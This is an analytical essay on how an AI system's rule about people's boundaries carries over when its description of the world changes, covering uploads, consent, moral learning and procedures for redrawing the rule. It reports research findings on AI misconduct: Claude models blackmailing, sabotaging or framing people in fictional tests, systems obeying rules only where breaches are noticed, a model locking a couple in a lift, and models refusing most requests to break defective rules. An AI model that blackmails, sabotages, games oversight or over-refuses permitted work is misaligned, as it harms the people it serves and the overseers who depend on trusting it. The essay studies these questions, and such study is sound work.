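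The system could not place the patient's body outside the boundary by comparing it to an old coat, because the examples it learned from treated a stranger reaching into someone's coat without asking as a violation. It also could not get consent by running the file and asking the copy afterwards, because the patient had to agree, however pleased the copy might be.

### Uploading everyone

A system could apply the same inference to the whole human species. If ordered to prevent human extinction, it might scan everyone, run the copies and let the bodies die. Whether it had succeeded would depend on what "human" means, and Sauchelli finds that people who warn that AI might kill "us" rarely specify who "we" are.

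Sauchelli considers a definition that covers *Homo sapiens* and any biological organisms properly related to us, such as a species that evolves from ours and can still enjoy our books. Sauchelli calls being one of these organisms property H. The definition has the advantage of including our descendants while excluding a hostile AI. But it also excludes uploads, so anyone who believes people could survive as uploads can't define extinction as the loss of H.

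Animalists have the opposite difficulty. Suppose the environment collapses and people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with machinery. They might later return to biological bodies. An animalist who uses H has to call this extinction, though Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would not. On some versions of the psychological approach, by contrast, an event that destroyed everyone's memories could be extinction even if every body stayed alive.

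Sauchelli doesn't choose between the theories, but doubts that a digital system could have the kind of consciousness that makes us who we are. If that doubt is correct, a system that uploads everyone kills them and keeps only records of them. If it is wrong, people who die while a system waits lose their chance to be uploaded. That is a serious loss too, but asking people first lets each of them decide which risk to take.

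### Running copies as data

A rule that protects only bodies leads to the opposite error, because it gives a running copy no more protection than a spreadsheet. Bradley and Saad show how bad this could be with a story set in 2080, in which the company OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma. They stipulate that she becomes conscious and has at least the mental abilities of a normal adult, but they don't present her treatment as a forecast.

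OpenMind's engineers put Emma in situations that tempt her to act against humanity. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again. They make her feel fear whenever she has certain thoughts, until she stops having them. For office work, they keep resetting her to a moment when she thinks she has just returned from a nice holiday. They delete many versions of her. One stage lasts about ten million years of Emma's time and just under two years of everyone else's. The volunteers whose brains OpenMind scanned had all agreed, so none of this breaks a rule that protects only bodies.

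Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. Extending the boundary rule to copies would deal with about half of them, though this way of sorting them is not theirs:

| Covered by a boundary rule for copies | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Destruction | Creation, since there is no Emma yet to ask |
| Brainwashing | Deception, which reaches her through her simulated senses |
| Surveillance of her thoughts | Exploitation |
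| Stunting her abilities | Confinement |
| Suffering, when engineers induce it directly | Disenfranchisement |

Emma's case also shows that protecting uploads as continuations of particular people isn't enough, because her makers began with an average of thousands of brains. Bostrom and Shulman's principles would cover her, because under them two beings with the same functioning and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

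OpenMind might argue that it makes up for the harm by giving Emma plenty of pleasure later. Bradley and Saad reply that later pleasure rarely cancels a wrong even within one life, and that it can't do so between lives, because a holiday for the final version does nothing for the versions that the engineers deleted.

A designer can avoid both errors with a rule that protects living bodies and running copies alike, but such a rule would require a great many permissions. Someone who made a thousand copies of themselves for a single task would need the agreement of all thousand before deleting them. If Dalrymple's doubts about counting individuals are right, it may not even be clear whether the copies count as a thousand individuals.

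A company could reduce that burden by making copies that always agree. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an exploited underclass. If OpenMind trained Emma to welcome deletion, her agreement would still meet Critch's requirement that it come from her own decision rule, even though OpenMind had created that rule.

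## What people and trained systems do with a learned rule in unfamiliar cases

Whether a hospital's AI system would decide that a patient is safe because a file is safe depends on what it learned from ordinary cases like the nurse and the needle. It could have learned the line people draw at the skin. It could have learned the reason for that line, which is roughly that people get to decide what happens to them. Or it could have learned a stand-in that matched both in training, such as whether the person flinches. All three would forbid a stranger from sticking someone with a needle. But only the second would forbid someone from resetting a sleeping patient's brain implant by radio, because the patient has had no say, even though nothing breaks the skin and nobody flinches.

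### Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it?

In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether young children see a rule as more than something adults enforce. An experimenter describes one child hitting another, or a child wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at a school in another country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, children usually answered that hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts someone, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine. Most could tell such cases apart by age four.

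*How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in this tradition. Children's behaviour fits their answers. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* reports that three-year-olds enforce moral rules on everyone, but conventional rules only on their own group. A child who had only memorized which acts adults scold children for would have little basis for answering a question about a school with no rule against hitting.

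These results don't refute the view that boundaries are set by convention. Turiel's moral cases include stealing, and where one person's property ends is largely a matter of convention. For example, a teacher can't make it all right to take another child's coat, but can decide which peg belongs to whom. The questions are also about the teacher's permission, while the boundary rule depends on the permission of the person affected.

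Turiel thought that children treat a rule as independent of authority when breaking it causes harm or injustice or violates someone's rights. Later experiments put this in doubt. Berniūnas and colleagues asked people in other cultures about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many participants said that such acts harmed nobody, yet judged them the way Turiel thought people judge only moral violations. Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his own water before drinking it, and they thought this was wrong even if the hosts had allowed it. Nichols concluded that strong feelings, such as disgust, set these rules apart. But when Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether anyone was worse off, 71 per cent said the other guests were, so people may have been responding to harm.

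In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) asked 30 American four-year-olds whether acts they had called bad would be okay if the teacher said so. The children answered "not okay" for 70 per cent of the moral violations, such as hitting, and 64 per cent of the conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas. The difference was too small to be reliable. This is one small sample against a large literature, and it excludes acts the children didn't call bad. Even so, it suggests that a child can recognize hitting as worse than wearing pyjamas without clearly understanding which rules a teacher may lift.

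### How far people stretch a few examples

Turiel's questions reveal which rules people think an authority can change. They don't explain how people work out what a rule covers, which adults rarely spell out. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues propose that people use the size principle, a result from the statistics of learning. If a hypothesis h covers |h| equally likely cases, the probability of seeing n particular examples, each drawn independently, is

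P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ.

A narrow hypothesis spreads its probability over fewer cases, so each example that fits it counts more in its favour. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a friend who owns dice with six to ten sides, picks one and rolls it twelve times without getting more than five. Any of the dice could produce this sequence, but it is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

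In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested the principle on 480 adults. Participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, each labelled "against the rule". Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking the rule, and then whether a purple, spiky visitor with a ribbon was.

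The table compares their answers with what the size principle implies for someone who initially considers a narrow rule (no ribbons for this group) and a broad one (no ribbons for anyone) equally likely. The calculation treats the four violators as independent draws.

| Violators' group, as a share of the island | Probability of the broad rule, by the size principle | Participants who applied the rule to the other group | Participants who applied it to the visitor |
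|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 53% |

People were more willing to extend the rule when the violators' group was larger, as the principle predicts, but they extended it much more often than the calculation warrants. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may favour inclusive rules. They also tested 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds used the group sizes, while five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everybody regardless of group size.

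The size principle favours a narrow reading of the boundary rule when all the examples fit that reading. Suppose a broad rule covers twice as many kinds of crossing as a rule about skin. Ten examples that all involve skin would then favour the skin rule by 1,024 to 1. However, this assumes that the examples could have come from anywhere in the broad rule's range. Nobody could have labelled a case about an upload before uploads existed, so the absence of such cases is no evidence that the rule excludes them, and a careful learner would leave open whether it does.

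The visitor's column suggests that people do something like this. Participants applied the rule to a stranger more often than to a group that had been on the island all along with no labelled violations. But the experiment tested who has to obey a rule, and people may reason differently about whom a rule protects.

People also tend to read a rule as forbidding them from doing something but not from letting it happen. In an earlier study by Nichols and colleagues, one example of a deliberate violation was enough to produce this reading. On this reading, a robot that may not inject a sleeping patient may still let someone else do it. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, found that participants who had first learned three rules that also forbade letting an outcome happen were more likely to read a new rule the same way. A designer might therefore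 be able to get a system to read the boundary rule more broadly by first teaching it other broad rules.

According to May, people also tend to assume that an action is allowed if no rule forbids it. A system that made this assumption and read its rule narrowly would treat every new kind of crossing as permitted. But May doubts that statistical learning explains how adults revise their moral views. Americans of many ages became more accepting of gay people after learning that their own children, friends or colleagues were gay, and many seem to have noticed that their old view was inconsistent with how they felt about those people. They had no new labelled violations to learn from, so this looks more like applying the reason for a rule than estimating its scope.

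### What language models pick up

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can learn a stand-in for its intended goal. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They called this goal misgeneralization.

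Language models start with far more knowledge of what people care about. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), models predicted people's ratings better than nearly all individual participants did. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models, apart from Grok and Meta's, treated breaches of social norms as morally trivial, rating them at about zero.

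It is less clear that this knowledge determines how models judge. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 227 pairs of phrases, each contrasting better and worse versions, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, and others in manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. In each model, the researchers identified the ten attention heads (components that carry information between words) that most influenced moral verdicts. These heads had about as large a share of the influence on other verdicts about conduct. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.

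The models could still tell the standards apart. When prompted to say what a phrase was "a matter of", they chose the same standard as human annotators 81 to 92 per cent of the time. But when Liga and colleagues removed or swapped the internal signal for the moral category, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models they tested this way. The models seem to distinguish hitting, as a moral matter, from pyjamas, but this distinction seems to have little effect on their judgements. The models are small by 2026 standards, and Liga and colleagues prompted them for verdicts, not for whether an authority could change those verdicts.

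Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, come closer to Turiel's question. They used the AI model Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In all but a control group of these requests, the rule did not deserve to be obeyed, for example because an employer had applied it retroactively or an authority had no jurisdiction. Screening removed cases where a reasonable person might have defended the rule. Across 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude 4.6 and GPT 5.4, the models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests to break these defective rules. The models engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases, but usually still refused to help.

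A model can recognize a reason not to apply a rule and still apply it. With a rule about people's boundaries, refusing too often is usually safer than refusing too rarely, but it can also do harm. For example, a system that learned to refuse any request to interfere with an implant might refuse to help patients switch off their own.

Models also make the opposite mistake and miss small changes of wording that matter. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models closely matched people's moral ratings on 30 familiar scenarios. The researchers then changed a few words to alter the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two about equally. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) hid the morally important facts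 among irrelevant details in new scenarios, and several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. Cases like these will often arise for a boundary rule after an ontology shift, because a description in cells contains thousands of facts and perhaps one of them is the patient's refusal.

Extra context can also weaken a prohibition. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added consequences, emotions or relationships to scenarios and measured how far models shifted towards breaking the rule. The average shift ranged from about zero for some cheating scenarios to 0.157 for depriving someone of pleasure. For depriving someone of freedom, which is probably the closest to crossing a boundary, it was between 0.084 and 0.096 for all three kinds of context. Some of this may be good judgment, since people make exceptions too. But if a rule yields to consequences,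 a system that can always find another relevant consequence could justify breaking it.

### Teaching the reason

The best evidence on whether reasons help comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied why Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional tests. The model's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and what it learned there didn't fully carry over to the tests, which gave it tools and a goal to pursue.

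The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also discussed the ethics of resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A different set of examples worked equally well with far less text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice, so the model itself had no temptation to resist. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its written principles more closely, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

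Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone when tested, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues also found that in one sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved significantly worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct depended on the name.

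*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that including reasons has the same advantage in small Qwen models with about 4 billion parameters. One of its tests is whether a model that learns to box its final answers to mathematics problems also does so for other questions. Together these results make it fairly likely that explanations help a rule carry over, although the responses with reasons may also have been better written in other ways.

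*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that rewards can't teach a norm. A system that follows a rule only when a breach would be noticed earns the same reward as one that always follows it, wherever trainers can notice breaches. Explaining the rule well doesn't show which kind of system it is, because trainers score the explanations too. Kutasov and colleagues did much of their training by having the model imitate examples, without rewards, and the gains survived later training with rewards. That is encouraging, but they measured the gains only in tests that the researchers could see. For a boundary rule, the worry is that a system would leave people's bodies alone but alter their gut bacteria, which nobody checks.

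### Do capable systems form the same concepts?

If separately trained systems came to divide the world in the same way, experiments as well as theorems about natural latents would support the learnability view. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design or one learns from pictures and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming and extends this to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

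Researchers test the hypothesis by giving two models matching items, such as pictures and their captions. Each model represents an item as a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure which items it places close together. Some scores compare the overall pattern of the two sets of lists, while others count how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making models larger can raise these scores even without real convergence. They corrected for this by shuffling the items so that they no longer matched and measuring the score chance would produce. After the correction, the convergence in overall pattern largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but not at similar distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*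 cautions that scores for neighbours and for overall pattern differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also notes that two models can match on which items are neighbours but differ on distances, which matters for a boundary. Suppose two models place a patient's body, brain implant, handheld unit and the manufacturer's server along a line, one at 0, 1, 3 and 10 and the other at 0, 2, 5 and 12. For each item, both models rank the other three in the same order of closeness. Now suppose the rule protects anything whose distance from the body is at most a third of the server's. In the first model the cut-off is 3.3, so the rule protects the handheld unit at 3 from being switched off, but in the second the cut-off is 4, so the rule doesn't protect the unit at 5.

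Comparisons with people have a similar gap. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether the factors that supposedly drive convergence, such as size and competence, also make a model more like human brain activity. That is a good test of whether human minds are part of the same trend. But a system could represent words much as a brain does and still disagree with people about whether a transplanted kidney belongs to the donor or the recipient.

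Agreement about pictures and words therefore gives some reason to expect that capable systems will have a concept close to "person", at least for ordinary people. It gives much less reason to expect them to agree about implants, donated organs and uploads, which are rare or absent in the data. It also doesn't show that a system with no human data would form the concept, because people took the pictures and wrote the captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on similar grounds to treating convergence as evidence of a single underlying reality, and suggests that some of it may reflect spurious correlations. On the paper's more modest reading, models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations. That would be consistent with the learnability view without establishing the objective view.

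### A test of the boundary rule

None of these experiments changes how a system describes the world and then tests whether it still follows a rule about people's boundaries. Moving Claude from conversations to tools changed what it could do, but a threat to reveal an affair was still the same kind of act. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes teaching a language model a rule through human feedback and then testing the rule in conditions outside the range of the model's training, though the model could still describe those conditions in familiar terms.

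A simulated world would be enough for a direct test. Its inhabitants could be bodies made of a few hundred cells, and the experimenter could control four things separately:

- which region is causally sealed off from the rest of the world
- what the inhabitants protest about when someone touches it
- which cells vary together, so that a learner predicting the world would group them
- which cells contain a red pigment, as a stand-in

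In training, the system sees whole bodies and learns to predict the world and to label acts as violations or fine. The labels take permission into account, and the four boundaries coincide in every example. The experimenter then replaces the system's camera with one that shows only cells, and trains the system further on prediction, with no new labels. To check that its ontology has changed, the experimenter can disable its old variables for bodies. If its predictions get much worse, it was still relying on those variables.

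The test starts with the old cases, now described in terms of cells. The right verdicts are known, so any change in the system's verdicts is a failure of translation. The test then moves to cases where the four boundaries disagree. Each boundary either has been crossed or hasn't, which gives 16 combinations, and training contained only the two in which all four agree. In the cases without permission, a system that follows the seal exactly will match the seal in all 16 combinations and each of the other boundaries in only 8, so its verdicts show what it learned. Repeating the cases with permission shows whether the system still takes consent into account after the change in description.

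Each grounding makes different predictions for a system that has learned the boundary which that grounding takes to be correct:

| Grounding | Old cases described in cells | The inhabitants' custom changes | A new device joins the sealed region | Systems trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Same verdicts | No change, unless the custom moves the seal | The rule protects the device | Agree if they measure the seal equally well |
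| Conventional | Same verdicts if the system can still recognize protests | Verdicts follow the new custom | The rule ignores the device until the custom includes it | Agree if they have watched the same inhabitants |
| Learnability | Same verdicts | No change, unless the custom alters which cells vary together | The rule protects the device if it varies with the body | Agree even if their cameras and designs differ |

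A system that had learned the stand-in would protect only red cells. The experimenter would need many systems with different designs, because a single system might follow the seal by luck.

The results would show what trained systems follow, but not which grounding is correct. If every system followed the seal, a conventionalist could reply that they had all learned the wrong thing. The experimenter could also attach a written reason to each label for half of the systems, and Anthropic's results suggest that those systems would do better on the new cases. But "because it breaks the seal" and "because the others would protest" fit every training case equally well, so whoever writes the reasons has to choose a grounding first.

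## Who may redraw the boundary after the description changes

Whichever of the three groundings is chosen, someone still has to decide what the rule protects once the system's description of the world has changed. The same patient may have several causal seals, capable learners may keep separate concepts for a body and the memories it carries, and a practice doesn't settle cases that have never come up in it.

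There are at least four ways to decide where the boundary lies under the new description. The system can translate the old rule itself, forbid any act that at least one plausible translation forbids, ask the people affected, or refer the question to an institution with the power to amend the rule.

### Three candidates and four acts

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A hospital's AI system has moved to a finer description and has three candidates for a person's boundary:

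- the body surface, which an act crosses only by touching or breaking it (credence 0.6)
- each living cell, on the reading that every cell has its own boundary and the patient can't give permission for it (0.1)
- the stored pattern, meaning the person's memories and character along with whatever carries them, whether a living body or a file (0.3)

The system is considering four acts. The patient has agreed to the first two, a vaccination and an antibiotic for an infected cut. Nobody has requested the third, an update to the patient's brain implant. The fourth is deleting the only backup of another patient, whose body has died.

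| Act | Violation if the boundary is the surface? | Each cell? | The pattern? | Total credence in a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | No | Yes | No | 0.1 |
| Antibiotic | No | Yes | No | 0.1 |
| Implant update | No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Deleting the backup | No | No | Yes | 0.3 |

The update touches no skin, but it changes what individual neurons do and, through them, the patient's moods. The four procedures give very different results:

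| Act | Translate, using the likeliest candidate | Forbid if any candidate forbids | Ask the people affected | Refer to an institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Permits under existing law |
| Antibiotic | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Permits under existing law |
| Implant update | Permits | Forbids | Forbids until the patient agrees | Forbids until there is a ruling |
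| Deleting the backup | Permits | Forbids | Finds nobody who can answer | Forbids until there is a ruling |

The last column assumes that new kinds of act have to wait for a ruling, which is itself a choice.

### Translating the rule automatically

De Blanc's map between corridors is a simple automatic translator. Armstrong's concept extrapolation is more ambitious. Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, describe it as extending a concept to a new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, a guide to this work, includes the extreme example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

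In Armstrong's version, the system looks for simple rules in the new model that give the old verdict in every old case. If two natural rules disagree about a new case, the concept has split, and the system should ask for help or become more cautious. Franklin and colleagues mention a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays but was detecting the chest drains doctors use to treat them. Armstrong would want the system to produce both classifiers and ask its programmers which one they meant.

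Automatic translation works best when only the description has changed, because the system can then test the new rule against the old cases and nobody has to wait for an answer. It becomes a problem when several translations pass that test. In the hospital example, a system that follows the most likely one permits all four acts, including deleting all that is left of someone, even though it assigns a 30 per cent probability to that deletion being a violation.

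The result also depends on how the designer lists the candidates. Suppose the designer splits the body surface into bare skin, skin with hair and skin with clothing, and gives each a credence of 0.2. The stored pattern then becomes the most likely candidate, so the system forbids the update and the deletion, although nothing about the patients has changed.

Adding up the credences avoids this problem. A system that forbids any act with a total above 0.2 would permit the vaccination and the antibiotic but forbid the update and the deletion, which is probably what most people would want. A limit of 0.35 would forbid the update but permit the deletion, even though a doctor can reverse the update and nobody can restore the only copy of a file. Someone has to choose the limit and decide how much worse it is to lose a whole person.

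### Forbidding whatever any candidate forbids

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, make the cautious procedure precise. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the right member sees. If the committee always follows its most worried member, it can't underestimate the danger.

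The committee still needs a way to exclude cranks. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable, given the data, and keep the nth theory if

P(nth) ≥ α × [P(1st) + … + P(nth)],

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. The system then rejects any act to which one of the remaining theories gives too high a probability of harm.

In the hospital, the body surface always stays on the list. The stored pattern stays if the cut-off α is at most 1/3 (0.3 divided by 0.9), and the cells stay if α is at most 0.1. Setting α to 0.2 would therefore drop the cells, permit ordinary medicine, and forbid the update and the deletion.

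But the theorem doesn't support that cut-off. It guarantees that the true theory stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. For a 95 per cent guarantee, δ is 0.05, so if the credences are the priors and the body surface is the true boundary, α has to be below 0.03. At that level the cells stay on the list, and a candidate with a credence of only 10 per cent stops the system from vaccinating anyone.

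Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, and it appeared in their experiment. An agent chose among ten options with uncertain rewards, and an option exploded and ended the game if its reward was too high. The safeguard rejected almost every option when α was close to zero, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but collected little reward. When α was close to one, the safeguard usually underestimated the risk from dangerous options.

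Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes a similar complaint about law. He argues that the precautionary principle in its strongest form is "literally paralyzing", because doing nothing is also risky and so the principle forbids it too. The boundary rule is slightly better because it forbids only crossings, so a system can always comply by doing nothing, but the patient with the infected cut would then go untreated.

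Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could show the agent what harmless behaviour looks like. Doctors have long provided such examples by vaccinating willing patients, so a translation of the rule that forbids this is almost certainly wrong. A system that treated old verdicts as certain would immediately reject the translation based on cells. It probably shouldn't treat them all as certain, because slave-holding societies were sure of verdicts that were wrong, but old verdicts should still make an absurd translation much less likely.

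The old cases can't decide between the surface and the pattern, because both fit them. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with two theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probabilities never change. The hospital's system could study molecules forever without learning whether the rule protects a surface or a pattern, so it needs someone to give a new verdict.

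### Whether caution needs a true answer

*Implications of automated ontology identification* questions whether an automatic procedure can guarantee caution. The post responds to a research problem about a machine that guards a diamond in a vault. People want a "reporter" that reads the machine's predictions and tells them whether the diamond is still there, even when events in the vault are too complicated for them to follow. The post asks for guarantees that the reporter will never answer yes when the true answer is no, and that it will correctly answer yes in at least one case outside the easy ones people had labelled.

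Under these modest requirements, one could add the reporter's new correct answers to the training cases, train another reporter and repeat. If every round added a case and the process ran to its end, the final reporter would answer every case correctly. It would have extended a human concept from a limited set of easy cases to situations that no human had imagined.

According to the post, this is hard to believe because the right way to extend a concept depends on what people want it for. In its example, the organizers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The organizers could have adjusted their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that suited their goals.

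A system that stopped before reaching such cases would also need to know a lot about people's goals. The discussion below the post gives the example of a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. All the organs are healthy, but the dog starves because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond is as good as the original. The system has to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to recognize that mirroring is fatal for the dog but harmless for the diamond, and that rotating either is fine.

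The post doesn't prove that such a procedure is impossible, and several commenters thought the repeated training was a distraction. One proposed a simpler argument, which appears in another copy of *Implications of automated ontology identification*. Two situations could share all their labelled cases and still have different right answers in a new case, so a safe reporter has to answer no there. The reply was that this would make all learning from examples impossible, yet people learn each other's concepts from very few examples. That is fair for concepts like cats and dogs, but with the implant update, people could mean either the surface or the pattern.

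The post's author defended it by arguing that if there is no true answer, it is hard to see what a safety guarantee could mean. Another commenter objected that assuming a true answer for every case already assumes "the whole ball game". This disagreement separates the objective view from the conventional one. On the objective view, the boundary has a true location even in new cases, and a cautious system avoids crossing it. On the conventional view, people have yet to decide whether the update crosses a boundary, so the system cannot yet be right or wrong about it.

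The commenter's solution suits a conventionalist quite well. The reporter needs true answers for only some cases and can call the rest ambiguous. A planner can then aim for situations where the answer is clear. It can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without classifying every possible arrangement of molecules as a person or not. In the hospital, the system can leave the implant alone and keep the backup. This approach fails only if every option is ambiguous, for example if the disk is failing and the only way to save the file is to run it.

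A conventionalist could also read the credences as forecasts of what people will eventually decide. The guarantee from Bengio and colleagues would then refer to a true answer. But a persuasive system could make its own forecasts come true by influencing what people decide.

### Asking the people affected

Dalrymple would rather involve people before a dispute arises, by building the system's ontology with humans in the loop. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says he ultimately wants boundaries to express prohibitions on harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. For this he needs boundary protocols, which would let a patient open a boundary to a surgeon without losing its protection against everyone else. He credits the idea to Critch and thinks a worked-out version would be strictly better than boundaries alone.

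*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes what such a protocol would have to do. People have a "perimeter of rights" by default, and consent suspends part of it for a particular act. A patient who agrees to have a tumour removed permits one surgeon to make certain cuts. The protocol would also have to specify how long the permission lasts and who can withdraw it while the patient is unconscious.

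Asking the patient works well for the implant update. If the patient clearly agrees beforehand, the update is permissible whether the boundary is the surface or the pattern, so the system doesn't have to work out which it is.

It is hard to find the right person to ask. If the boundary is the surface of the body, nobody is left to ask about the backup. If the boundary is the pattern stored in the backup, the system should ask the person in the file, but that person can answer only if someone runs the file, and nobody has asked whether they want to be run. The system needs at least a rough idea of where people are before it can ask them about their boundaries.

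People may also be unable to consent in terms they don't understand. O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that people consent to an act under a particular description, and that their consent doesn't carry over even to closely related descriptions. A patient who agrees to "a lower threshold" may not have agreed to "more frequent stimulation of the neurons that affect your mood", even if these are the same event. After an ontology shift, the descriptions could differ much more. *Contentment is not consent*, an article about the liberty of disabled people, cites the philosopher Dougherty's case of a patient and a medic with no common language. Dougherty holds that valid consent is impossible in this case, so the medic must openly justify any treatment by the patient's interests.

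One reply is that nobody meets such a strict standard. According to *Some limits of informed consent*, completely specific consent is an illusion. Consent procedures exist to limit deception and coercion, so they should let people control how much information they receive and change their minds later. *Advance research directives* describes a more radical account, in which consent is an act of speech that changes what other people may do, and its validity doesn't depend on how much the patient understands. That account seems too permissive for a system that understands far more than its patients, because the system could get valid consent from someone who was confused.

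The more modest reply is better. Patients can decide whether they want their moods altered without knowing about individual neurons, but they need a description that includes the effects they would care about. The example of the mirrored dog shows how a truthful report of good health can leave out the effect that matters. The right to change one's mind is also useless to a patient if the hospital has deleted their only backup.

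Refusal is easier to respect than consent because, as *Contentment is not consent* points out, an objection has force even when the person couldn't have given valid consent. So a system that can't explain its plan can still obey a patient who says no. The article also warns against treating contentment as consent, as a system would if it updated an implant overnight and took the patient's good mood in the morning as approval.

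### Referring the question to an institution

Franklin and colleagues note that parliaments spend much of their time clarifying concepts for new situations, and courts did the same for airspace and invisible fluorides. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows why written rules for AI need similar clarification. The researchers put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. They told the model that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety.

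He and colleagues then asked five open-weight models whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, telling every model to use the same method of interpretation generally reduced disagreement. But five models could still all agree on the wrong action, such as locking the lift. Legal systems have appeal courts to correct such errors, and He and colleagues find nothing comparable in how companies train AI.

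Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes a fuller institution. The "night watchman" would be a superintelligent AI, built with the agreement of the major powers, that prevents wars and large-scale terrorism. It would leave ordinary crime to national governments, so the proposal is useful here as a model for a procedure rather than as a plan for protecting individual bodies. A panel of humans, AIs, or AI-assisted humans would resolve ambiguities in its instructions. Changing its duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the major powers. Neyman would not name those powers in the rules, because the United States and China may not matter in a hundred years.

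An institution works best on questions that many people share and that can wait. It can hear evidence, give reasons and apply one answer to every implant, but it is usually slow. Neyman suggests that the AI could instead simulate the panel and follow whatever its members would agree on. This would be much faster, but an AI that predicts a panel well doesn't gain the panel's authority, any more than an AI that predicts judges gains theirs. If the simulation were detailed enough, the simulated members might also be uploads, whose own boundaries are among the things in dispute.

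It is also unclear whether powerful parties would accept the rulings. A commenter on Neyman's post pointed out that impartial human judges have long been available, yet powerful states have rarely deferred to them.

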